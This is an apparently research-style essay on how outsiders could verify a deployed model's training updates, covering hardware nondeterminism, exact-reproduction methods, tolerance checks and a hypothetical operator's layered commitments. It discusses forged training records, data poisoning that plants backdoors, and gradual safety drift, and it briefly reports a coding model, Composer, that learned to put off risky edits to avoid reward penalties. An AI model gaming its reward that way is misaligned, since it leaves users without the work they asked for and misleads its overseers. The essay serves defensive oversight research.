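Computers round the result of nearly every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, 1.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.008 rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most training, split long sums into many parts, and different chips split them differently.

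Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained networks on three types of NVIDIA chip with the same software and seed, and with the software's deterministic options on. Runs on the same type of chip gave identical results, but runs on different types diverged. Even with the same seed, one of the five chips they compared produced different random numbers from the others when a program generated more than 40,960 at once.

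*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) calls a computation deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine, and reproducible if it gives the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware. Most training software offers only determinism. Different chips can give different results because they add numbers in different orders, round either once or twice when they multiply and then add, and differ in whether they treat extremely small numbers as zero.

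The number of chips also affects the results, especially in the low-precision formats that make training cheaper. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split a language model across four chips instead of two and counted how many of its predicted tokens changed. The switch changed 18 times as many tokens in a 4-bit number format as in a common 16-bit one.

### How a small difference grows

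Whether a rounding error matters depends partly on when it occurs. For example, the loss $\tfrac14(w^2-1)^2$ for a single weight $w$ has minima at 1 and −1 and a local maximum at 0. Its gradient is $w^3-w$. Near 0, a step of plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the weight by about 1.1, so two runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 move apart and settle at 1 and −1. Near 1, each step multiplies the gap between two runs by about 0.8, so the same difference of 0.002 would shrink to about 0.0002 in ten steps.

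Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured this in real networks. They trained a network partway, copied it, changed the copy slightly and trained both on the same batches in the same order. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two sets of final weights, $w$ and $w'$. The barrier is the largest amount by which it exceeds a straight-line blend of the losses at the two ends:

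$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\; L\big(\alpha w+(1-\alpha)w'\big)-\alpha L(w)-(1-\alpha)L(w').$$

In the one-weight example, the barrier between 1 and −1 is 0.25, the height of the hump. A barrier of zero means both runs ended in the same low region.

For a small image network, changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a barrier. Changes made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect, and halfway through, only very large changes produced any barrier. Unlike in the example, the distance between the two runs did not grow exponentially.

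Summers and Dinneen (2021) found in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* that changing a single bit at the start of training made runs differ about as much as changing the seed. The variation in performance stayed about the same for training lengths from 50 to 2,000 epochs, so a step budget within that range would not have made the runs more alike.

An update to a deployed model starts from pretrained weights, which should be well past the most sensitive phase of training. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were far more stable than newly initialized ones, but that more pretraining did not always help. They fine-tuned checkpoints of the language model MultiBERT taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, and on two of the tasks the last checkpoint was the least stable. Longer pretraining also reduced stability when they fine-tuned OLMo on mathematics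 problems.

In the fine-tuned language models, the distance between the final weights correlated little or not at all with the barrier. This is a problem for a verifier who compares only weights, because two runs with similar weights may not have learned the same thing.

### Average accuracy and particular behaviours

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that the differences between standard training runs are mostly harmless. He trained a small image network 60,000 times, changing only the seed. On a test set of 10,000 photographs, the best run was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the worst, and the standard deviation in accuracy was about 0.15 points. But when he split the test set in half, the quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other, so most of the apparent difference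 in quality was luck with particular photographs.

He then estimated how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar photographs. If a share $q_i$ of runs gets photograph $i$ wrong, and errors on different photographs are independent, the variance of the error rate on $n$ photographs is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(1-q_i).$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and he measured 0.149. Independent errors therefore leave a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.149^2-0.145^2}$, or about 0.03 points, unexplained. By this measure, the runs were almost equally good.

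The runs still gave different answers. About 36% of them labelled one photograph correctly, and about 61% labelled another correctly. Average accuracy stays steady because a run that gets one photograph wrong gets others right, but that is of little help to someone who depends on a particular answer.

Jordan also reports exceptions. When he fine-tuned BERT-large, a language model, 1,000 times on one task, the estimated standard deviation was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for a smaller version. Networks trained on photographs of objects varied by about 0.03 points on similar photographs but 0.26 on sketches. Deployed models are often fine-tuned and given unfamiliar inputs, so his reassuring result may not apply to them.

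In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models on Dolly and Alpaca, with five seeds for each combination, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes over Dolly, the share fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

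Some of that range comes from the test, because the models chose their words partly at random. This alone could give each score a standard deviation of up to about 2 points, and five such scores would typically span less than 5 points. The observed span was 9 points, but it was the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and number of passes, so chance could explain much of it. Fine-tuning increased harmfulness substantially in every combination, whatever the seed.

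The two findings are compatible, because average accuracy on familiar data can stay the same while a behaviour nobody was training for changes. Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments on insecure code are clearer evidence of this than the range of harmfulness scores, because three models became significantly misaligned with one seed but not the other. An operator therefore cannot justify a loose tolerance by showing that its runs have the same average accuracy.

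### What a tolerance lets through

SciCheck, the system that Nguyen and colleagues tested on small networks, measures a segment's error relative to how far the segment moved:

$$e=\frac{\|\hat w-w_{\text{end}}\|}{\|\hat w-w_{\text{start}}\|}.$$

The trainer records $w_{\text{start}}$ and $w_{\text{end}}$, and the verifier repeats the steps from $w_{\text{start}}$ to get $\hat w$. To set the tolerance, the verifier repeats segments of its own honest run and multiplies the largest error by ten.

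For one type of image network, some GPU operations did not give exactly the same result each time, and the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a record passes even if its end point is off by 84% of the distance the segment covered. In one dishonest run, the trainer skipped the last 15 of a segment's 50 steps, and the run passed because the error was 0.58 and that verifier's tolerance was 0.65. Yet the same check rejected about 3% of honest runs of this type.

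A small tolerance per segment can add up over many segments. Rounding errors from an honest run would partly cancel, but if each of $S$ segments may end a distance $\varepsilon$ from the honest result and all the deviations point the same way, they total $S\varepsilon$, ignoring how later training changes them.

The tolerance could be much tighter if hardware were the only source of difference. Srivastava and colleagues compared pairs of models trained on different chips with pairs trained on the same data in different orders:

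| Average distance between | Different chips | Different data order |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 1.1 | 133.2 |
| Outputs | 0.26 | 5.3 |

Changing the order affected the weights about 120 times as much as changing the hardware did, but affected the outputs only about 20 times as much. A verifier could allow for hardware differences and still reject a typical change of order, although the margin is smaller for the outputs, which users see.

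Ruling out deliberate deception is harder. Forging a record can take less computation than honest training, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test SciCheck against forgers who design records to pass it. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, 2023) found that different data can produce almost the same update, though not when the difference involves outliers. A match within a tolerance is therefore weak evidence that the operator used the listed data, and it cannot show that the operator left out one ordinary customer's records.

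One of the two main replies from defenders of verification is to replace a single loose tolerance with many tight ones. *TAO* (2025) sets error bounds for each operation in a network and narrows any disagreement down to a single operation, which a verifier can examine closely. It reports about 0.3% extra latency on Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. That figure excludes the work of resolving a dispute, and it gives little indication of how much work it would take to check a long training run.

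The other response is to make honest reruns produce identical results and to accept only an exact match. An update that differs slightly then fails the check, because changing a single bit changes the hash.

### Making repetitions identical

Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer compute in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. This removes most differences between chips. The rest occur when a result lies so close to a rounding boundary that one chip rounds up and another rounds down. In those cases the trainer logs the rounding direction and the auditor copies it. Auditors using different NVIDIA chips reproduced every weight exactly when training an image network with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning GPT-2, which the researchers list at 117 million.

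The log gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom to choose rounding directions that lead to a model it prefers. Auditors needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, but that adds up to at least 20,000 choices over 1,000 steps. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a trainer could not plant an arbitrary behaviour this way, because the data and settings stay fixed, but they leave a full analysis to future work. Coarser rounding eliminated the corrections in their tests.

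Checking the training of OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, requires no such log. Donaghy and colleagues wrote software that adds numbers in the same order on every kind of chip and computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position. The data order is also the same for any number of chips. They released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can replay a pretraining step on an NVIDIA chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and compare the result bit for bit.

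No volunteer could repeat the whole run on such a machine, so the proposal is to divide the steps among many auditors. Someone has to coordinate them, because if auditors choose steps at random and together make as many replays as there are steps, about 37% of the steps go unchecked.

Rhyner and colleagues avoid having to fix the order of addition. If a machine adds whole numbers and has enough digits for every partial total, it never rounds, so any order gives the same answer. In a test with a 4-bit format, they found that a 24-bit total was enough for 99.2% of the matrix-multiplication results. Their software checks with little computation whether the total has enough bits for a result, and computes the rest exactly. In a 200-step run of Qwen3-8B-Base, the training states were identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips.

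| Method | Largest model tested | Time compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million weights | 1.2–1.4 times for the trainer, 1.3–1.7 for the auditor |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion | 5.2–6.8 times, according to Rhyner and colleagues |
| Rhyner and colleagues | 8 billion for the comparison between chip makers | 1.12–1.77 times, measured on models of 8 to 14 billion |

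Each row has its own baseline. Rhyner and colleagues compare their method with training in the same 4-bit format without the guarantee. With larger inputs, their method was still faster than ordinary 16-bit training. The low figure applies only to the 4-bit format, and 200 steps is a short test.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition of large models is a "tractable engineering problem". It cites a method for running models deterministically that at first reduced throughput by about 61.5% and later by about 34%, and that has been extended to reinforcement learning. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a leading openly published model, is deterministic from end to end. This suggests that determinism is practical at large scale. But it mainly helps a company repeat its own runs.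 An outsider would also need the data, the training states and suitable hardware.

### Settings that did not run as declared

An operator can also misreport a run by accident. Iyer (2026), in *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale*, described training a language model with 896.5 million weights on two desktop machines, using an open program called nanochat. He later checked his first version against the saved files and published corrections:

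| Setting | First version of the report | What the files showed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining batch | 131,072 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
| Fine-tuning | About 2,700 steps of 8,192 tokens | 485 steps of 1,048,576 tokens |
| Saved checkpoints | Every 500 steps | Only the last |

The fine-tuning took less than a fifth of the reported steps and would easily have met a step budget of 2,700, but it processed about 23 times as many tokens. The batch size was missing from the launch command because the program had used its default. There were no intermediate checkpoints, so nobody could check part of the pretraining without starting from the beginning.

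Two other settings did not do what their names suggest. A warm start was supposed to load the optimizer state from earlier training, but someone had renamed the file, so the run started with fresh averages. The learning-rate schedule had no lower limit at zero, so its multiplier could turn slightly negative on the last step. Iyer saw a multiplier of −0.02 in a later run of 49 steps. He had not kept the logs of the two original fine-tuning runs, so the size of the error there is unknown.

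A negative learning rate reverses the step, which under plain SGD raises the loss on the batch. The effect here was probably tiny, but a promise that sets only an upper limit on the learning rate would allow negative rates. The promise should also rule out rates below zero.

Repeating the run with the same software would not have exposed the schedule error, because the second run would contain the same error. A verifier also has to compare the values promised in writing with those the program used at each step.

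### What outsiders can check in 2026

For a fully public model, anyone with ordinary hardware can check that a training step leads exactly to the next recorded state. OPEN-1B shows that this works for a model with 1.61 billion weights, if the developer designs the run for it and accepts much slower training.

Short training runs of a model with eight billion weights can be repeated exactly on another maker's chips in one number format. Only auditors who have data-centre chips and whom the operator trusts with the weights, optimizer state and data could use this method. The researchers who designed it ran both sides of the published test, so the result is weaker evidence than an independent audit would be. Composer 2 is about 130 times larger than the tested model, and none of these tests shows that an outsider could check one of its updates.

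If an operator has not made its training reproducible, an auditor can still rerun segments of it and check whether the results match the operator's within a tolerance. This can expose large discrepancies, such as training that never happened, but the evidence that it works comes from much smaller models and does not rule out careful forgery.

Customers who reach a model only over the internet cannot check any of this themselves. They do not have the weights, so they cannot even compute the hash. They must rely on the operator, an auditor or attested hardware to confirm which checkpoint they are using.

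## Which combination of commitments would mean something

An audit can only confirm that an operator did what it promised, so the promise has to rule out the changes that customers worry about. Suppose a company trains its assistant every Monday on the past week's user feedback, for 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. A business customer that has tested the assistant wants to know how those updates could change it. The company and the wording of its promise are hypothetical, and the judgements about which changes each version of the promise would still allow are inferences from the experiments. Nobody appears to have tested the complete set of controls on a real product.

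### Five versions of one promise

The company begins with hyperparameters alone.

> Version 1: Each week we will train the assistant with AdamW for 500 steps, at a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 64. An annex lists every other setting, including the constants in the reward formula.

A weight that moves in the same direction at every step ends about 0.005 from where it started. Kim and colleagues eliminated a model's refusals with random noise of about that size, so a serious change is still possible within this limit. The operator can still choose the data, their order, the starting checkpoint and the optimizer state. It can also train as often as it likes and keep the result it prefers.

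The run uses 32,000 examples. If users rate two million answers in a week, the operator can pick any 32,000 of them.

> Version 2: We will train only on feedback that meets our published admission rule. Before training starts, we will publish a hash of all the feedback that qualifies.

In January the operator can publish the rule it will apply to March's feedback, but not a hash of the feedback itself, because users will be rating answers from a model that does not exist yet. The rule should state which records qualify, how a user's response becomes a reward, how many records one source may contribute, and what happens when more records qualify than the run can use.

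If the rule covers only which records may enter training, the operator can still choose among those that qualify. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on just 100 harmless instructions. In one condition, avoiding the examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 83% to 54.2%. Even the 100 least conflicting examples left the rate above 52% in every condition, so a ban on harmful content would not have protected the model. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes a way to rank training examples by how much they weaken refusals, which an operator could use to either preserve refusals or weaken them. The rule should therefore require the operator to use every qualifying record or a random draw from them.

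A random draw also makes a cap on records per source more effective. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If the run draws 32,000 of two million records, or 1.6%, an attacker needs about 15,600 qualifying records to expect 250 in the training data. One busy account could supply them all if there were no cap, but a cap of five per account means the attacker needs more than 3,000 accounts. The 250 figure comes from particular experiments and is not a safe limit in general, but the cap makes an attack harder at any threshold.

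The operator also needs a way to correct the rule. Jackson and colleagues describe how Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward formula. Under an adaptation commitment, the operator could make such a change if it published the new rule before collecting the feedback the rule applies to.

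The operator keeps the records and, after training, shows an auditor a random sample of them. It can also give each user a receipt with the hash of their feedback, so they can check that the published hash tree includes it. Receipts would expose records the operator left out, but not ones it invented. The operator can still choose which 32,000 records to use and in what order.

> Version 3: After we publish the hash, a public draw will supply a random number. The hash and that number will determine which qualifying records we use, their order and every other random choice in the run.

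Choi and colleagues' seed scheme for successive datasets suits weekly training on stored feedback. The public draw sets the seed, which the operator could otherwise pick from about 4.3 billion numbers.

Because of the delay, some of a week's feedback is already several days old when the company trains on it, and after the first few steps the model in training is no longer the one that users rated. Jackson and colleagues ship a new checkpoint every few hours partly to avoid this mismatch, which they say makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The delay also doesn't stop the operator from choosing the run's starting weights and optimizer state.

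> Version 4: At the end of each update we will publish a hash of the weights, the optimizer's averages, the step counter and the training software. The next update will start from exactly that state.

Each run now has only one possible result, apart from rounding differences between machines, but that result can still be bad. If users reward flattery that week, the run will make the assistant more flattering, and every hash will still match. The operator can also choose not to release the result, or declare the run a failure and repeat it.

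> Version 5: We will release the result only if it passes an acceptance test on prompts that an outside tester keeps secret. On each of the tester's reference prompts, the result's KL divergence from the previous version must be at most 0.02.

The KL limit keeps the probability of any behaviour on a reference prompt within 10 percentage points of its previous value, so these prompts should leave out whatever the update is meant to teach. The operator has no direct control left over behaviour on these prompts, but it can still influence the model by choosing among several compliant runs or by making many small updates that add up. It can also still change behaviour on prompts that nobody measures.

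### Published schemes and provable limits

Akgül and colleagues combine most of the controls in the first four versions. Besides the origin of the data, their manifest covers eligibility filters, seed policy and optimizer settings, and the operator can register its hash before training, together with hashes of the data and the starting weights. A chain of hashes links the optimizer state at each step to the next. The proof checks the manifest's quotas with the inequality

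$$\sum_{t} M e_t \le \gamma .$$

Here $e_t$ marks the examples used in step $t$, $M$ assigns each example to a category, and $\gamma$ holds the maximum for each category. If each category is one customer, the inequality enforces the cap per source.

If the reported speed holds up, proving the company's 500 steps would take 2.3 to 4.3 hours, which fits easily into a week. The approximations that make the proof possible raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%. The system handles only LoRA training, and each proof covers one run, so a customer would not learn how many other runs the operator discarded.

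Other research tries to prove how far the finished model can change if someone alters a limited number of examples. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) replaces each weight with a range. At every step it computes the range of possible gradients, allowing for the worst examples an attacker could insert, and widens each weight's range accordingly.

The one-weight example shows how this works. Suppose every batch contains ten copies of example A, an attacker may replace one of them, and the program clips each example's gradient to between −1 and 1. The learning rate is 0.1 and the weight starts at 0:

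| Step | Weight without an attack | Range from the method | Range an attacker can really reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.151 to 0.193 | 0.153 to 0.191 |

The computed range always contains the real one, but it is slightly too wide after the second step because the method combines the worst weight with the worst gradient even when they cannot occur together. Over many steps and weights, this excess can make the range useless.

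If a model gives the same answer for every combination of weights in the final ranges, no permitted change to the data could have altered that answer. A customer could use this to check whether any single source could have changed a particular response. The calculation needs the hash to identify the data, the cap to limit how many examples one source can change, and the hyperparameters to determine how far those changes can spread.

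The method usually adds less time than an ordinary training run takes. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues retrained the last layer of a small network that examines retinal scans, using examples of a new disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before retraining until at least 20% of those examples were mislabelled. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), an earlier paper on the approach, claims that the approach works with Adam as well as SGD.

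Nobody is yet close to calculating a useful guarantee for a language model such as the company's assistant. For a model with ten weights and 128 training examples, the fast method gave ranges with a total width of 340. An exact calculation reduced this to 15 but took 54 minutes instead of two seconds. The ranges grow faster with larger networks and higher learning rates, and more slowly with larger batches, so a low learning rate would help the company.

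### Choosing among a hundred compliant runs

Operators usually prefer to promise maximum values, so that they can adjust their settings later. But if the promise is "at most 500 steps at a learning rate of at most 0.00001", ten learning rates and ten stopping points already give 100 compliant models. If a share $q$ of compliant runs has some unusual property, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent runs has it is

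$$1-(1-q)^N .$$

If a property appears in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one run has it is about 10% with ten runs and 63% with 100. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so 100 models from ten runs give the operator less choice than 100 models from separate runs. The property can be anything that the operator can measure and the acceptance test doesn't check, such as how often the assistant recommends the company's own products.

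Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much the choice of checkpoint within a run affects accuracy. They examined 75 fine-tuning runs of 249 to 756 steps on models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, and saved a checkpoint every 25 steps. Within a run, the best and worst checkpoints typically differed by 3.5 percentage points in accuracy. Some of that difference is probably chance, because the test had a limited number of questions, and some may come from early checkpoints that had not finished learning.

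An honest operator gains little from choosing which checkpoint to keep. When Chang and colleagues used about 300 held-out mathematics questions to pick the most accurate checkpoint, it beat the last one by only 0.01 points on new questions, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Another selection method gained 0.15 points, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.37. They consider the gain unresolved rather than zero, but any gain is probably small. A promise always to keep the last checkpoint should therefore reduce accuracy very little. It would also prevent the operator from selecting for something other than accuracy, though the study did not measure that kind of selection.

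If the operator does choose among checkpoints, it must not report results on the same prompts it used to choose. Chang and colleagues point out that reusing the prompts makes the chosen checkpoint look better than it is.

The promise could keep its maximum values and also require the operator to announce exact values each week before the public draw. The operator should log every run under a consecutive number, including runs that crash or fail the test. Each entry would contain the announced settings, the hashes, the test results and, if the operator did not release the model, the reason. A customer could then put the number of runs into the formula above. The log should also show which version served users and when. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists lost deployment records among the ways updates make models less safe, and selecting, loading and rolling back a model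 among the operations that need attention.

Even a right to skip updates gives the operator some control. Suppose each weekly update shifts a hidden property by a random amount that averages zero. An operator that releases only the updates that increase the property will raise it by about 0.4 standard deviations a week on average. The promise should therefore require the operator to release every update that passes, or to log a reason for skipping it that an auditor can check.

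### Fifty-two small updates

If every weekly update moved a weight by 0.005 in the same direction, the weight would move by 0.26 in a year. The KL limit in Version 5 also allows changes to accumulate, because it applies only to the change since the previous week. Suppose the assistant refuses a harmful request with probability 0.9, and each update lowers this as far as a divergence of 0.02 allows. The probability falls to 0.83, then to 0.75, and after ten updates to about 0.06, although every update complies with the limit. If the same limit applied to the divergence from the launch version, the second update would exceed it, with a divergence of about 0.075.

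Selection makes this worse. If the weekly effects simply add up, an operator who picks the best of 100 runs each week, gaining 2.5 standard deviations each time, shifts the hidden property by about 130 standard deviations in a year. Chance alone would typically shift it by about 7. Real effects will not add up so neatly, but repeated selection pushes in one direction, while chance effects partly cancel out.

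Experiments on language models show that losses can accumulate. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn. They combined refusals, truthfulness and bias in a safety score from 0 to 100:

| After training on | Ordinary fine-tuning | With their protective method |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 91.4 | 91.4 |
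| Medicine | 78.3 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| Programming | 43.6 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 81.6 |

After the first three subjects, the score on a test of general knowledge had fallen only from 46.1 to 44.8, so a capability acceptance test would not have caught the problem. The protective method keeps updates away from directions that matter for safety. After each subject, it also compares the model's refusal rate with the original model's and retrains if the rate has fallen by more than 5%. The safety score still dropped by about two points per subject, possibly because the check covers only refusals on 200 requests, while the score also counts truthfulness and bias. These results come from one preprint, and Guo and colleagues used a learning rate twenty times the company's, so the results do not predict how fast the company's assistant would change.

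The operator also cannot assume that the decline will be steady. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports that Qwen3-8B's safety score fell gradually early in fine-tuning and then collapsed, although the weights had moved in the harmful direction throughout. Small drops in safety over the first few updates are therefore weak evidence about the size of the next drop.

Medical statisticians call the gradual decline of approved products "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates it for a diagnostic program. A manufacturer could release an update if it correctly identified a larger share of either diseased or healthy patients, and neither rate fell by more than 5 points. Each proposed update lowered one rate by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which rate fell.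 When the test compared each update only with the last approved version, both rates ended up significantly worse than at the start.

Testing only against the first version also failed. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between decline and improvement. This test approved nearly all of them, presumably because the declining models still performed well enough compared with the first version. Feng and colleagues recommend requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved version, which controlled the decline in their simulations. However, testing against only the latest version gave better average performance when the models mostly improved.

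The FDA similarly wants comparisons with both the previous version and the original. The assistant's operator should keep the launch version and every approved version working, so that a tester can run old and new models on the same current prompts. Old test scores alone are not enough, because users' questions change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that the usual statistical protection against bio-creep holds only if the data distribution stays the same throughout.

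A fixed reference will eventually block changes that customers want. The operator could then ask customers to test a new version in full and accept it as the reference, instead of updating the reference automatically each week.

A limit on the learning rate can also restrict accumulation directly if the operator controls the direction of each step. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* describes a method that removes from each gradient the component that would change a safety loss $\ell$. Let $p_t$ be what remains. A small plain SGD step along $p_t$ leaves $\ell$ unchanged to a first approximation, so only curvature can raise it. If $\ell$ is $K$-smooth, then

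$$\ell(w_T)-\ell(w_0) \;\le\; \tfrac12 K\eta^2\sum_t \|p_t\|^2 .$$

If gradient norms are at most 1, the company's 500 steps in a week could raise the safety loss by at most $2.5\times10^{-8}K$, and a year of updates could raise it by at most $1.3\times10^{-6}K$. Version 1 lacked this kind of guarantee. But the company uses AdamW, and if a billion weights each move by $\eta$ at every step, the same calculation gives a bound of $25K$ for one week, which is far too loose to help. The operator would also have to remove the safety component after Adam's rescaling, because the rescaling changes the direction of the step.

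### Controls and their costs

The table pairs the inputs an operator can vary with the controls that restrict them. This pairing is a proposal based on separate pieces of evidence, so the controls could interact in ways nobody has measured.

| What the operator could vary | Control | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | Published maximum values, and exact values announced before each run | Less room to adjust settings | Limits the size of a change but not its direction |
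| Which feedback qualifies | Admission rule with rewards and a cap per source, and a hash of all qualifying records | Storage, and work on the rule | False accounts; harmless-looking data can do damage |
| Which qualifying records it uses, and their order | Random draw and shuffle from a public number chosen after the hash | Older feedback | An unlucky draw |
| Starting weights and optimizer state | Hash of the full training state, or a hash of the weights and a declared reset | Storage for about three numbers per weight, or fresh averages each week | A hash cannot predict how the checkpoint will respond |
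| Training software | Hash of the code and a log of the values it used | Slower training if reruns must match exactly | Errors in the code itself |
| Which run or checkpoint it releases | Log of every run, and a rule to keep the last checkpoint | Probably little or no accuracy | Runs on undeclared machines |
| Behaviour after an update | Secret acceptance test and a KL limit | An outside tester, with fresh prompts each week | Prompts that nobody tests |
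| Drift over many updates | The same checks against the launch version and every approved version | Keeping old versions in working order | Properties that the checks do not measure |

### Careless and dishonest operators

An honest operator can do without much of this, including a public random number and a cryptographic proof, because its main risks are mistakes, such as a default batch size that nobody noticed or a file of optimizer averages that failed to load. Software can enforce the promised limits, record the values used at each step, reset Adam correctly and shuffle with a recorded seed. The operator should also keep the last checkpoint, compare each update with both the previous and the launch version, and be ready to restore an old one. It also needs new test prompts regularly, because reusing the same ones would gradually fit its decisions to the test, even without any intent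 to cheat.

Each of these measures prevents some mistakes on its own. Partial measures achieve much less against a dishonest operator, who can shift the manipulation to whatever is left unfixed, such as the optimizer state.

To hold a dishonest operator to the promise, other people also have to take over parts of the process. Someone else has to draw the random number, keep the log and write the secret prompts. An auditor has to rerun training segments with a tight tolerance, or check a proof of the whole run. Attested hardware or a trusted inspector has to confirm that users receive the approved model. If the operator can train on machines that nobody else knows about, it can leave runs out of the log. Fixing the settings, data, seed and stopping point before training limits the harm, because a hidden run with other inputs would produce a model that does not match the published commitments.

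Invented feedback would still pass all these checks if the operator created the accounts before publishing the hash. An auditor could contact a random sample of the customers whose feedback the run used and ask whether they gave it. If 250 of the 32,000 records were false and invented customers could not answer convincingly, checking about 380 records would give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.
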